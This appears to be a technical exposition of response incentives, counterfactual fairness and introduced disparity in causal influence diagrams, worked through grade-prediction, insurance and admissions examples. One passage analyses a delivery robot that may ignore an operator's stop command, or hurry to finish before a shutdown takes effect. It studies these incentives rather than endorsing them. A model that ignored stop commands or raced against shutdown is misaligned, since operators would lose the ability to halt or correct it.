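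Carey's definition also allows *soft interventions*, which replace a variable's function with another function, not necessarily a constant. This doesn't change which sets have the incentive. Under any given setting of the noise, a soft intervention gives the variables particular values, and fixing them at those values directly would produce the same decision.

Duplicates make an observation dispensable, but the agent may also need one observation to make use of another. In the earlier example, the agent multiplies its observations $X$ and $O$ to recover a coin $B$. Suppose now that $X$ is the first coin itself and not a copy of it, so that $O = X \cdot B$. The agent still needs $X$ to recover $B$, so $X$ is material.

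Yet $X$ has no response incentive in this model. If an intervention flips $X$, then $O$ flips too, so their product is still $B$ and the decision stays the same. The agent does use $X$, and would decide differently if $X$ changed while $O$ stayed fixed.

Carey describes materiality as a special case of response incentives. This is true of the graphical criteria, because the arrow from a requisite observation to the decision is a directed path in the minimal reduction. The cipher example is a model where the claim fails. To find out whether changing an observation would change the decision, we have to follow all of the observation's effects.

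### Optimal policies that respond without needing to

A variable with no response incentive can still influence an optimal policy's decisions. Carey and colleagues describe an insurer's model that predicts car accidents from a driver's address and marital status. In their diagram, marital status has no connection with accidents, so an optimal predictor can ignore it but does not have to.

Suppose that in one district exactly half of the married drivers and half of the single drivers have an accident. Any prediction for this district is right half the time. A policy that predicts accidents only for the single drivers responds to marital status and is as accurate as any other. There is still no response incentive, because another optimal policy treats all the district's drivers alike.

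A tie of this kind disappears if the accident rate moves slightly away from one half, but some ties remain whatever the probabilities are. Suppose the grade predictor also chose the wording of a letter to each applicant, while its score still depended only on the predicted grade. An optimal policy could then word the letters differently for men and women, whatever the grade probabilities were.

Without a response incentive, the task does not force the agent to respond to the variable, but something else, such as the training data or the system's starting point, can still produce the response. If the variable is a non-requisite observation and affects nothing else the agent sees, the designer can prevent the response by deleting that input, without changing the best attainable score.

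### How strongly and in which direction

The definition requires only that some intervention on the variable change the decision under some setting of the noise, so a response incentive can be present whether the variable affects many people's outcomes or few. Race has a response incentive in both of the schooling models given earlier for the grade predictor. Under the flipping noise, changing race changes the prediction for every applicant. Under the alternative, in which some applicants attend a fixed school regardless of race, it changes the prediction for only 60%.

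No experiment on race and schooling could distinguish these two models. Among all models in which school matches race 80% of the time for both groups, the share of applicants whose prediction would change can be anything from 60% to 100%, and these two models give the extremes. Carey notes that measuring the strength of a response incentive means comparing what an agent did with what it would have done in the same circumstances, and that data alone may not settle this. He suggests either making further assumptions or finding definitions that are easier to test.

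An agent may also gain very little by responding to a variable that has a response incentive. Suppose the first answer on the application form is always correct and the second is wrong one time in a thousand. Every optimal policy now follows the first answer when the two disagree, so the first answer has a response incentive. Without the first answer, accuracy would fall only from 0.9 to 0.8992. A test of accuracy might never distinguish a predictor that relied on the second answer from an optimal one.

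A response incentive also does not indicate which way the agent will react. This matters most when a designer wants a response. Suppose a delivery robot meets an obstacle on one trip in ten, and its operator gives a stop command on exactly those trips. The robot observes the command. It scores 1 for a completed delivery, 0 for stopping and −10 for a collision, so it averages 0.9 by stopping on command. If it could not receive the command, its best policy would be to stop on every trip and score 0. The command therefore has a response incentive, and the robot responds as the operator wants.

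The robot has an incentive to heed the command only because the operator knows something it does not. If the robot gets a sensor that always detects the obstacle, it learns nothing new from the command, so the command becomes non-requisite and loses its response incentive. The robot still averages 0.9, but it can do so while ignoring the operator. If the operator later sees a danger that was not part of the task, an optimal robot might drive on.

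The command also lacks a response incentive if the operator never gives it in the modelled task. The robot's score then does not depend on how it would respond to the command, so a robot that would ignore it is as optimal as one that would stop.

An agent can have a response incentive and still respond in the wrong way. A robot that scores only for completed deliveries and loses power one minute after a shutdown command has a reason to hurry when it hears the command. Hurrying satisfies the definition just as well as stopping would. Carey uses a much stronger condition in his model of safe shutdown, where an obedient system must shut down with certainty whenever a person asks it to.

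If a diagram excludes a response incentive for a stop command, some optimal agent ignores the command, but a diagram that admits the incentive offers little reassurance. Everitt and colleagues list as a limitation that graphical analysis gives only yes-or-no answers. They propose further work, which they call causal mechanism design, on how to give agents an incentive to respond appropriately.

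## Response incentives on a sensitive attribute

The operator of the delivery robot wants it to respond to a command, but the university does not want its grade predictor's output to depend on race or gender, the two *sensitive attributes*. The simplest precaution is to withhold the attribute from the predictor, which the fairness literature calls fairness through unawareness. The grade predictor is not given race, yet race still affects its predictions through the student's high school.

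### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a standard that this predictor fails. A predictor is *counterfactually fair* if each possible prediction for a person would have been just as likely had her sensitive attribute been different. Write $A$ for the attribute, $X$ for the person's other observed characteristics, $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction and $\mathcal{E}$ for the noise. Then for every $x$ and $a$ that can occur together, every prediction $y$ and every alternative value $a'$,

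$$P(\hat{Y}_{A=a}(\mathcal{E}) = y \mid X=x, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}_{A=a'}(\mathcal{E}) = y \mid X=x, A=a).$$

Both sides condition on the same facts about the same person, including her actual attribute, even if that attribute is not an input to the predictor. Everitt and colleagues apply the definition to policies in general, with the decision $D$ in place of the prediction and the agent's observations in place of $X$.

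Computing the right-hand side takes Judea Pearl's three steps. Suppose an applicant with $R=0$ attended school 0. *Abduction* infers her noise terms from these facts. Under the flipping noise, her school noise cannot have flipped, but her education noise still has a 1 in 10 chance of flipping. *Action* replaces the function for race with the constant 1. *Prediction* recomputes everything downstream with her noise terms unchanged, so she attends school 1 and the predictor gives her a high grade. Her actual prediction is low, so the probability of a high prediction is 0 in the actual case and 1 in the counterfactual, and the predictor is unfair to her. When the facts leave the noise uncertain, abduction gives a probability distribution over its values. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) also allows abduction to return a set of compatible values.

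The counterfactual comparison lets an applicant's school change along with race. Comparing applicants with matching inputs would show no effect of race, because two applicants from school 1 get the same prediction whatever their races.

### The equivalence theorem

Everitt and colleagues proved that, in a model with one decision, all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if the attribute has a response incentive. Where the incentive exists, more data or better training cannot produce a predictor that is both optimal and fair, so the designer has to accept a lower score or change the task.

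One half of the proof assumes that the attribute has no response incentive. Some optimal policy then makes the same decision under every intervention on the attribute, whatever the noise. Its decisions therefore have the same probabilities with and without the intervention, so the policy is fair.

For the other half, suppose some optimal policy is fair. It may still respond to the attribute, like the earlier predictor that tosses a coin for each applicant and reverses the result for men. That predictor is fair because the definition compares only the chances of a high prediction, which are one half for either gender. Kusner and colleagues consider a stricter version, which requires the two predictions to agree with probability 1. They prefer the original, partly because it is unclear whether adding independent randomness to a prediction is unfair.

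Everitt and colleagues therefore turn the fair policy into one that does not randomise. For each set of observations, they list the decisions that the fair policy makes with positive probability, and the new policy always chooses the first one in some fixed order. Every decision on the list must be optimal, since the fair policy would lose utility if it sometimes made a suboptimal one. If the list stays the same when the attribute changes, the new policy's decision also stays the same, and the attribute has no response incentive.

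However, the two definitions treat impossible events differently. A policy responds to a variable if its decision changes under at least one setting of the noise, even one with probability zero, whereas fairness concerns only settings that can occur. The proof, which Carey repeats in his thesis, ranges over every noise setting but relies on conditional probabilities, which carry no information about settings that never occur.

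Taken literally, the theorem can fail when the model includes noise values with probability zero. Suppose a fair coin decides each applicant's school, but the school's noise term has an extra value, with probability zero, under which school follows race. The best policy still predicts a grade equal to the school. Under the extra value, changing race changes the prediction, so race has a response incentive. Yet the policy is counterfactually fair, because that value has probability zero. Deleting such values from the model fixes the problem without changing any expected utility or any probability in the fairness definition.

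Counterfactual fairness and the absence of a response incentive also differ when policies can be randomised. Suppose that every applicant in the population has $R=0$ and that there are three schools. Pupils from North always get high grades, pupils from South always get low grades, and half of those from Central get high grades. Had their race been different, half of Central's pupils would have gone to North and half to South, and nobody else would have moved. An optimal predictor can toss a coin for each applicant from Central. This is counterfactually fair, because such an applicant has an even chance of a high prediction with either race. But every optimal policy responds to race, because whatever it predicts for an applicant from Central, she may be one who would have gone to the school with the opposite prediction had her race been different.

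This cannot happen if the attribute has no causes in the model and each of its values occurs, as with race and gender in the grade predictor. In that case, some North pupils with $R=1$ would have attended Central had their race been different. Their high prediction, now certain, would then have depended on a coin toss, which is unfair to them. It also cannot happen under the version of the definition in *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025), which compares the two distributions separately for each setting of the noise.

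### Possible and incentivised unfairness

Kusner and colleagues gave a graphical test in which a predictor is counterfactually fair if it depends only on variables that the sensitive attribute does not influence. Unfairness is therefore impossible if the diagram has no directed path from the attribute to the decision. A path makes unfairness possible, but the test doesn't show whether the task encourages it.

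In the grade predictor, race and gender both have a path to the predicted grade, so this test clears neither, whereas the response incentive criterion clears gender. In the earlier accident predictor of Carey and colleagues, the inputs are a driver's address and marital status. Both tests clear age, because it affects accidents but not the inputs. They don't clear race, because it affects address, which affects how many accidents are recorded.

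| Attribute | Path to the prediction | Path in the minimal reduction | Counterfactual unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | No | No | Impossible |
| Marital status | Yes | No | Possible, but never needed for accuracy |
| Race | Yes | Yes | Possible, and accuracy may require it |

The entry for race includes the word "may" because the criterion shows only that at least one model with this diagram has the incentive. Kusner and colleagues describe a case in which the effects of race cancel. An insurer wants to predict accidents, which depend on how aggressively a person drives. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do drivers of a certain race, who are no more aggressive than anyone else.

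For example, let race $A$ and aggression $B$ be independent fair coins with values 0 and 1. Let $X = A + B$ measure how strongly the driver prefers red, and let accidents equal $B$. An insurer that sees only $X$ and minimises squared error predicts $X/2$. If a driver's race were 1 instead of 0, her preference for red would be one point higher and her predicted accidents half a point higher, although her driving would be the same. An insurer that also sees race predicts $X - A = B$, which is always correct and does not change with race.

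In this example, the insurer must observe race to avoid responding to it. Race is a material observation with no response incentive, like the coin in the earlier cipher example, but if race is hidden, the insurer has an incentive to respond to it. The fair insurer also treats two drivers with the same $X$ differently if their races differ, because one is aggressive and the other is not. A test that compares applicants with matching inputs would wrongly classify this as discrimination, just as it wrongly classified the grade predictor as non-discriminatory.

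### Removing high school from the grade predictor

No such cancellation occurs in the grade predictor, whose only optimal policy copies the high school and is therefore unfair with respect to race. Even a predictor that observed education, and so was always right, would be unfair, because race influences education through the school. Kusner and colleagues make the same point about loans. If race affects who defaults, for example because prejudiced employers turn qualified people away, even a perfect forecast of default is counterfactually unfair.

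Everitt and colleagues propose taking away the predictor's access to high school. This removes the only path from race to the prediction and so ends the response incentive, but in this example accuracy falls to that of a coin toss.

| What the predictor observes | Best accuracy | Response incentive on race | Gain from adding race |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school and gender | 0.9 | Yes | 0 |
| Gender | 0.5 | No | 0.24 |
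| Gender and race | 0.74 | Yes | Already observed |

In the redesigned system, race has value of information. If it leaked into the inputs, accuracy would rise to 0.74 and every optimal predictor would use it. Everitt and colleagues warn that an unexpected correlation between the attribute and an input may cause such a leak. For example, if race influenced home address and the two matched 90% of the time, a predictor that received the address would reach an accuracy of 0.692, and the response incentive on race would return. A designer who removes an input because of a response incentive should therefore check whether the attribute has gained value of information and which remaining inputs could serve as proxies for it.

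Under the flipping noise, the university has no milder remedy. Each applicant has an equally likely counterpart with the same noise and the other race. Flipping race flips the school, the education and the grade, so the two applicants have opposite grades. A fair predictor predicts a high grade with the same probability for each, so it is right half the time on average, even if it observes race, school and gender together.

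Later methods for building fair predictors reach the same result. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* describes one that averages the prediction for the actual person with the prediction for her counterfactual version, weighting each by how common its value of the attribute is. If the estimated chance of a high grade is 0.9 for an applicant from school 1 and 0.1 for her counterpart from school 0, the weighted average is 0.5 for everyone.

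The loss of accuracy can be much smaller when the inputs contain information that race did not shape. Kusner and colleagues used survey data on 21,790 students at 163 US law schools to predict first-year grades from entrance test scores and earlier grades. They thought that race and sex influenced all of these, so no observed variable was safe to use directly. One of their fair predictors infers each student's "knowledge", a hidden variable they assume is independent of race and sex. The other subtracts the part of each score that race and sex predict and uses what is left.

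| Predictor | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| All inputs, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Test scores and earlier grades only | 0.894 |
| Fair, from what is left of the scores | 0.918 |
| Fair, from inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair predictors have errors about 5% and 6% larger than the error of the predictor that uses every input. The data can confirm these errors but not that the predictors are fair, since they are fair only if the causal model behind them is right.

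### How many applicants the unfairness affects

No experiment can tell apart the two earlier models of schooling: the flipping noise, and the model in which 60% of applicants attend the school that goes with their race and a coin decides for the rest. The grade predictor is unfair to race under both, but the models disagree about which applicants it treats unfairly. This table covers applicants with $R=0$ and shows how often a change of race would change their prediction:

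| Applicant's school | Share of applicants | Flipping noise | Coin for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| School 0 (low prediction) | 80% | 100% | 75% |
| School 1 (high prediction) | 20% | 100% | 0% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 60% |

The second row matters most to anyone settling a complaint. An applicant with $R=0$ from school 1 has a high predicted grade. Under the flipping noise, her predicted grade would have been low if her race had been different, so her race helped her. In the other model, her race made no difference. Among all applicants with $R=0$, 80% lose and 20% gain because of their race in the first model, while 60% lose and none gain in the second. An experiment assigning race could measure only the net effect, which is 60 percentage points in both models.

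Kusner and colleagues reject a definition based only on such averages because it would allow strong discrimination against half the population as long as equally strong discrimination in favour of the other half balanced it. This is a good reason to want a definition that applies to individuals, but someone then has to supply the missing facts about them. Kusner and colleagues accept that the required assumptions are in general unfalsifiable, even with experiments on every variable, and describe them as provisional conjectures. They suggest looking for a predictor that is approximately fair under every candidate model when experts disagree about which is right.

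Even the presence of the incentive can depend on facts that no experiment can establish. Suppose that school matches race exactly half the time. This could happen because a coin flip decides each applicant's school and race plays no part, or because a coin flip decides whether each applicant attends the school that goes with her race or the other one. In both cases, race and school are unrelated in the data, and assigning race at random would show no effect. But a predictor that copies the school is unfair to no one in the first case and unfair to everyone in the second, because there changing any applicant's race would change her school and therefore her prediction.

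A diagram without a path from race to the decision rules out unfairness whatever the functions are, so a designer who removes high school does not need to know how race affects schooling. The designer still has to justify each missing arrow, and in the two-coin example, no experiment on race and school would show whether the arrow between them belongs in the diagram.

The mechanism also affects how much accuracy a predictor must give up to be fair. In the model where a coin decides for the rest, suppose the university could identify the 40% of applicants who would have attended the same school whatever their race. It could predict from the school for those applicants and toss a coin for the others. This predictor would be fair and have an accuracy of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66. Under the flipping noise, no fair predictor can have an accuracy above 0.5.

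### What it means to change someone's race

A more basic objection is that "the same applicant with a different race" may not describe anyone. Experimenters cannot assign race the way they assign a drug, and a person's race is bound up with her family, her neighbourhood and how others have treated her. It is unclear what would remain of the applicant to compare if all of these changed, or in what sense her race would be different if none of them did.

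Kusner and colleagues reply that denying that race or sex can be a cause is counterproductive. They treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many specific interventions, each of which may be feasible even if nobody could carry out all of them together. For example, experimenters who randomise the names on job applications intervene on the race that an employer perceives. Kusner and colleagues add that claims of unfairness already presuppose causal chains from race to outcomes.

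This answers the claim that race cannot be a cause, but the modeller must still choose which interventions the shorthand stands for. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues that to understand what counterfactual fairness requires, one must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the actual one.

Whether the grade predictor is fair depends on what "race" means. Suppose it means the race that an admissions officer would infer from the applicant's name. Changing the name does not change the school she attended, so the predictor is fair. If "race" instead covers everything that follows from being born into one group rather than another, changing it also changes the school, so the predictor is unfair. Both verdicts are correct because they concern different questions. The modeller should therefore state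 what the race node stands for before using the diagram to identify incentives.

The result also depends on how the modeller represents the family. Suppose an applicant's race always matches her mother's, and that the mother's race influences the high school, perhaps by limiting where the family can live, but the applicant's own race does not. The diagram then has arrows from the mother's race to the applicant's race and to the school, but none from the applicant's race to the school. Under the criterion, there is no response incentive on the applicant's race, even though 80% of one group and 20% of the other get high predictions. Kusner and colleagues anticipate this problem and attribute it to the choice of protected attributes. They argue that if race is on the list, its causes should normally be on it as well. Once the mother's race is listed, there is again a response incentive on a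 protected attribute.

### Demographic parity

*Demographic parity* requires each decision to be equally common in every group. Anyone can check it from a record of decisions, without a causal model. If counterfactual fairness were equivalent to demographic parity, checking it wouldn't require a causal model either.

Under one condition, counterfactual fairness does imply parity. Suppose the attribute has no causes in the model, as with race and gender in the grade predictor, and both $a$ and $a'$ occur. Then for any fair policy,

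$$P(D=d \mid a) = P(D_{a'}=d \mid a) = P(D_{a'}=d \mid a') = P(D=d \mid a').$$

The first step averages the fairness condition over everything the agent might observe. The second holds because $D_{a'}$ depends only on the noise terms of other variables, which are independent of the attribute. The third holds because setting the attribute to $a'$ changes nothing for people who already have that value.

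Kusner and colleagues call counterfactual fairness a counterfactual analogue of demographic parity, but they prove parity only when the background variables that the prediction uses can be worked out exactly from the attribute and the other observations. Otherwise, their predictors may rely on estimates of those variables, and the estimates can differ between groups.

Parity does not imply counterfactual fairness. If a coin flip decides whether each applicant attends the school associated with her race or the other one, half of each group gets a high prediction, so parity holds. But every applicant's prediction would change if her race were different. If the attribute has causes in the model, a policy can also be counterfactually fair without satisfying parity, as the example of the mother's race shows.

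The two standards therefore differ, but records of decisions show only part of the difference. If the attribute has no causes in the model, an auditor who finds unequal rates can conclude that the policy is counterfactually unfair. When the rates are equal, the auditor needs causal assumptions to tell a policy that treats everyone fairly from one whose unfair effects cancel out.

Everitt and colleagues point out that the incentive approach can be applied to any definition of fairness, not just counterfactual fairness, by asking whether every optimal policy violates it. Carey mentions later work on *introduced unfairness*, which occurs when predictions differ more between groups than the true outcomes do. The grade predictor also introduces unfairness. Among applicants with $R=1$, 74% get high grades, compared with 26% of those with $R=0$, a gap of 48 percentage points. The predictor's only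 optimal policy predicts high grades for 80% and 20% of these groups respectively, which widens the gap to 60 points.

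## Fair and unfair routes of influence

A response incentive on race makes every optimal policy counterfactually unfair, whatever route the influence takes. In the grade predictor, race influences the prediction only through the high school, and a university might reasonably use an applicant's schooling to predict her grades. Carey and colleagues report this objection to treating every route as unfair, and illustrate it with their accident predictor, where race affects the prediction only through the driver's address. An insurer could defend using the address, so perhaps a definition of fairness should allow that route and forbid others.

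### The Berkeley admissions case

The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted a smaller share of women than of men, but women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Within departments, women did slightly better than men.

Suppose that one department admits 60% of the men who apply and another admits 20%, and that each admits women at a rate 2 points higher. If 75% of men but only 25% of women apply to the first department, the university admits 50% of men and 32% of women. If women kept their choice of department but were treated as men, it would admit 30% of them. The route through department choice therefore lowers women's admission rate by 20 points, and the direct route from gender to the decision raises it by 2. Both effects violate counterfactual fairness.

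*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) calls a variable *resolving* if the sensitive attribute influences it in a way that we accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows *unresolved discrimination* if a directed path runs from the attribute to the decision without passing through a resolving variable. In the Berkeley example, if department choice is resolving, only the direct path from gender to admission counts as unresolved discrimination, and that path favours women.

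This definition treats every route as suspect until someone justifies it. Kilbertus and colleagues also describe the opposite default, which accepts every route except those through a *proxy*, such as a person's name. A predictor avoids proxy discrimination if intervening to change the proxy's value does not change the distribution of predictions. If the proxy doesn't influence any of the predictor's other inputs, it is enough to leave the proxy out of the inputs. Otherwise, the predictor may need the proxy as an input to subtract its influence on the others.

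Whether the grade predictor counts as discriminatory depends on how high school is classified. If high school is a resolving variable, the predictor has no unresolved discrimination by race. If high school is a proxy, the predictor has proxy discrimination, because assigning all applicants to school 1 gives them a high prediction and assigning them all to school 0 gives them a low one.

### Path-specific fairness

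One variable can carry both acceptable and unacceptable effects, so a single label on the variable cannot separate them. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) therefore label routes instead. They define a decision as fair to a person if it would have been the same had her sensitive attribute been different along the unfair routes but unchanged along the fair ones.

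One method corrects the inputs that an unfair route has affected. Suppose a biased aptitude test gives members of one group 10 points too few. Each point on the test adds half a point to a later course mark, and a predictor adds the two results. An applicant from this group scores 55 on the test and 20 on the course, so her uncorrected total is 75. The bias lowered her test score by 10 points and her course mark by 5, so her corrected total is 90. If the group's course marks also differ for a reason that the analyst accepts, the method doesn't correct that difference.

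The correction keeps the information about how the applicant did compared with others in her group. Chiappa and Gillam object that earlier methods discard this information, either by averaging over all the affected variables or by cancelling the test score. But to make the correction, the analyst must know the size of the bias and how it spreads, which requires a causal model of the whole process. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) proposes a related method, which infers hidden traits from the variables the analyst considers fair and predicts from those traits.

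Someone has to judge which routes are fair before applying any of these methods, and the diagram may not contain the facts needed to make that judgement. Everitt and colleagues point out in their 2019 preprint that the route through department choice looks acceptable if Berkeley used department choice to fit the right number of students into each department, but unacceptable if Berkeley lowered admission rates in the departments that women preferred to admit fewer women. The arrows from gender to department choice and from department choice to admission are the same in both cases.

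Legal and academic definitions do not settle the labels either. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) surveys earlier definitions, which are based on statistical dependence, causal effects or intentions, and concludes that the term has no single clear meaning. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) describes a legal definition by Prince and Schwarcz, under which an input is a proxy if it predicts the outcome because of a causal link between the protected characteristic and that outcome. Under this definition, high school would probably not be a proxy in the grade predictor, since it predicts grades through its own effect on education. It would be a proxy if schools made no difference to education and race affected grades by some other route.

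### Combining response incentives with value of information

Everitt and colleagues propose examining the decision-maker's objective instead of relying on the labels. They compare two universities that both use department choice to decide whom to admit. One wants good students and the right number in each department, so it has no use for an applicant's gender once it knows which department they chose. The other also wants to skew the balance of men and women, so gender has value of information for it, and it may use department choice to infer gender. Only the second university has an incentive for what the law calls disparate treatment.

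An outsider may be unable to discover a university's real objective or to label the routes correctly. Everitt and colleagues argue that machine learning is easier in this respect, because developers know a system's training objective and inputs.

A few months later Carey and colleagues suggested combining this test with the one for response incentives. Under the combined criterion, a task gives an incentive for unfairness only if the sensitive attribute has both a response incentive and value of information. The criterion gives these results for their accident predictor:

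| Attribute | Response incentive possible | Value of information possible | Combined criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | No | Yes | Cleared |
| Race | Yes | No | Cleared |
| Marital status | No | No | Cleared |

The insurer would like to know drivers' ages but has no input that age influences. It has an input that race influences, but once it knows the address, also knowing race would not improve its predictions of recorded accidents. The combined criterion therefore clears all three attributes, though neither test alone would clear all of them.

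The verdict on race overlooks bias in how accidents are recorded. In this example, address affects whether accidents are recorded but not whether they happen. Suppose that 10% of drivers in every district have an accident, and that the police record 90% of accidents in one district and 50% in another. The insurer then estimates the risks as 9% and 5%. If 80% of one racial group and 20% of the other live in the first district, the average predicted risks are 8.2% and 5.8%, although both groups have accidents at the same rate. The combined criterion does not flag this gap, because it treats recorded accidents as the true outcome.

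The grade predictor also passes the criterion. Race has a response incentive there, but it adds nothing once the predictor knows the high school. Dropping high school from the inputs gives race a value of 0.24 but removes its response incentive, so the redesigned predictor passes too.

Under this definition, a predictor that observes only gender and race does have an incentive for unfairness, since race then has both properties. But if race is replaced with a postcode that matches it perfectly, the predictor makes the same predictions, and learning an applicant's race would no longer improve them. Race then has no value of information, so by definition the predictor has no incentive for unfairness. The graphical test does not rule out the incentive, because the diagram does not show that the match is perfect. Still, the definition is an incomplete account of unfair incentives, because a predictor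 with a perfect substitute for race doesn't meet it.

### Introduced total variation

Another approach compares the predictions with the outcomes they are meant to predict. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, define the disparity in a variable as the difference between its averages in two groups. *Introduced total variation* is the size of the disparity in the predictions $\hat{Y}$ minus the size of the disparity in the true labels $Y$:

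$$|\mathbb{E}[\hat{Y}\mid a_1]-\mathbb{E}[\hat{Y}\mid a_0]| \;-\; |\mathbb{E}[Y\mid a_1]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid a_0]|.$$

For race in the grade predictor, the earlier gaps of 60 and 48 percentage points give 0.6 − 0.48 = 0.12. The predictor introduces this disparity because it is rewarded only for exactly correct predictions, as it would be under *0/1 loss*. An applicant from school 1 has a 90% chance of a high grade, so the predictor does best by predicting a high grade for every applicant from that school.

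Now suppose the predictor may give any number from 0 to 1 and is penalised by the square of its error. Its best prediction is the chance of a high grade, which is 0.9 for school 1 and 0.1 for school 0. The average prediction is then 0.74 for applicants with $R=1$ and 0.26 for those with $R=0$. These averages equal the groups' actual shares of high grades, so the predictor introduces no disparity.

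Rounding increases disparity more when the evidence is weaker. In an example from Ashurst and colleagues, a model predicts whether job applicants will pass a hiring test from whether they studied mathematics or statistics. Mathematicians pass 51% of the time and statisticians 49%. Since 80% of the men and 20% of the women studied mathematics, the pass rates of men and women differ by only 0.012. Under 0/1 loss, the best model predicts that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail, which raises the disparity to 0.6 in the predictions. In the most extreme model in their proofs, the sensitive attribute completely determines the input, and a disparity of 0.02 in the labels becomes a disparity of 1 in the predictions.

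#### When a diagram admits it

Ashurst and colleagues proved that a diagram admits an incentive for introduced total variation if and only if some requisite observation is d-connected to the sensitive attribute without conditioning on any variable. "Incentive" again means that every optimal predictor introduces total variation. If no requisite observation carries information about the attribute, some optimal predictor gives both groups the same average prediction, so its disparity is zero and cannot exceed the disparity in the labels.

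This condition requires only an open path, whereas a response incentive requires a directed path. In the earlier example where the mother's race influences the school and the applicant's own race does not, the applicant's race has no response incentive but is correlated with the school through the mother's race. If schools affect grades as before, the predictor still introduces a disparity of 0.12 under 0/1 loss.

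One of the constructions in the proof shows that predictions can differ between groups even when their success rates are the same. Suppose that 60% of each group succeed, and that a test reveals who will succeed in one group but is blank for everyone in the other. Under 0/1 loss, the best prediction from a blank test is success, so an optimal predictor predicts success for 60% of the first group and 100% of the second.

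#### The role of the loss function

For some losses, including squared error and cross-entropy, a common loss for training classifiers, the best prediction is the expected label given the inputs. Ashurst and colleagues proved that, for these losses, the diagram can admit the incentive only if it meets two further conditions. The attribute must not be an input, and it must be d-connected to the score given the inputs, which is the graphical condition for value of information.

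If either further condition fails, adding the attribute $a$ to the inputs $x$ does not change the expected label, so the averages must match:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{Y}\mid a]=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x]\,\big|\,a\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x,a]\,\big|\,a\big]=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid a].$$

This theorem gives the combined criterion some support. If the attribute has no causes in the diagram and is not an input, the graphical conditions for introduced total variation under squared error are the same as those of the combined criterion. A predictor that passes both graphical tests therefore cannot be forced to widen the gap between groups if its developers use a suitable loss, such as squared error. The grade predictor shows that this guarantee does not hold under 0/1 loss.

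The two approaches disagree when the attribute is an input. Under squared error, giving the predictor the attribute always removes the incentive to introduce disparity, even where it creates a response incentive. Ashurst and colleagues illustrate this with a music course. Men and women are equally talented and equally likely to pass the final test, but an initial test is biased: every talented man passes it and only 90% of talented women do. These are the best predictions of the chance of passing the final test:

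| Student | Gender hidden | Gender an input |
|---|---|---|
| Man who passed the initial test | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| Woman who passed | 0.905 | 0.903 |
| Man who failed | 0.095 | 0.05 |
| Woman who failed | 0.095 | 0.136 |
| Average for men | 0.52 | 0.5 |
| Average for women | 0.48 | 0.5 |

When gender is hidden, the predictor can't distinguish test failures due to a lack of talent from those due to the test's bias, and it introduces a disparity of 0.04. When gender is an input, the predictor can correct for the bias, and the disparity disappears. This counts against fairness through unawareness. However, women who passed the initial test get a slightly lower prediction than they did when gender was hidden, and Ashurst and colleagues accept that these women may consider this unfair.

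Turning the predictions into decisions can also remove the benefit. If the course accepts everyone whose prediction exceeds 0.5, it accepts exactly those who passed the initial test, whether or not gender is an input, and the disparity is 0.05. Ashurst and colleagues note that accepting each person with a probability equal to their prediction would preserve the averages. In the grade predictor, drawing predictions at random in this way would keep the racial disparity at 0.48 but reduce accuracy from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

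Ashurst and colleagues generated random six-variable models to see how often the incentive arises when a diagram permits it. Under 0/1 loss, introduced total variation exceeded 0.01 in 20% of 1,000 models that met the general condition. Under a loss from the better-behaved class, it exceeded 0.01 in 16% of 1,000 models that met the stricter conditions. Most models whose diagrams permitted the incentive therefore showed little or no effect. Random models are a poor guide to real admissions or insurance data, but an auditor with access to a system's predictions and the true outcomes can measure introduced total variation directly.

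#### Amplified effects along one route

A predictor can reduce the overall disparity while creating a new one along a particular route. Suppose human reviewers score job applicants, giving 5 points for a degree in either mathematics or statistics. They unfairly add a point for men and subtract one for women. There are equal numbers of men and women, and 80% of mathematicians are men while 80% of statisticians are women. A model trained to minimise squared error, with the degree as its only input, gives mathematicians 5.6 points and statisticians 4.4.

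The gap between men and women falls from 2 points to 0.72, so introduced total variation is −1.28. But the model penalises people for studying statistics, which the reviewers never did. Ashurst and colleagues measure this with the *path-specific introduced effect*, which is the attribute's effect on the prediction along chosen routes minus its effect on the label along the corresponding routes. For the route through the degree, it is 0.72 − 0 = 0.72. A diagram admits an incentive for this effect if and only if at least one of the chosen routes leads from the attribute to the prediction through a requisite observation.

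This is a serious problem for resolving variables. An auditor who considers a degree a reasonable ground for hiring would classify it as resolving and pass the model, even though the model uses the degree as a proxy for gender. Ashurst and colleagues warn that methods which suppress unfair routes during training could make this worse by pushing the unfair effect onto a route classified as fair. The analyst needs to know how much influence a fair route ought to carry. If the labels are fair along that route, the corresponding effect on the labels gives a benchmark.

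### Verdicts on the grade predictor

The criteria give these verdicts on the grade predictor's treatment of race when it observes high school and gender:

| Criterion | 0/1 loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No response incentive (counterfactual fairness) | Fails | Fails |
| No unresolved discrimination, if high school is resolving | Passes | Passes |
| No proxy discrimination, if high school is a proxy | Fails | Fails |
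| Not both a response incentive and value of information | Passes | Passes |
| No introduced total variation | Fails (0.12) | Passes (0) |
| No introduced effect through high school | Fails (0.12) | Passes (0) |

The last two rows agree because race has only one route to the grade and to the prediction. They are the only criteria here that depend on the loss function, so they are the only ones under which the university could fix the predictor without changing its inputs. Path-specific fairness matches the second row if the route through high school is fair, but the predictor violates it under both losses if that route is unfair.

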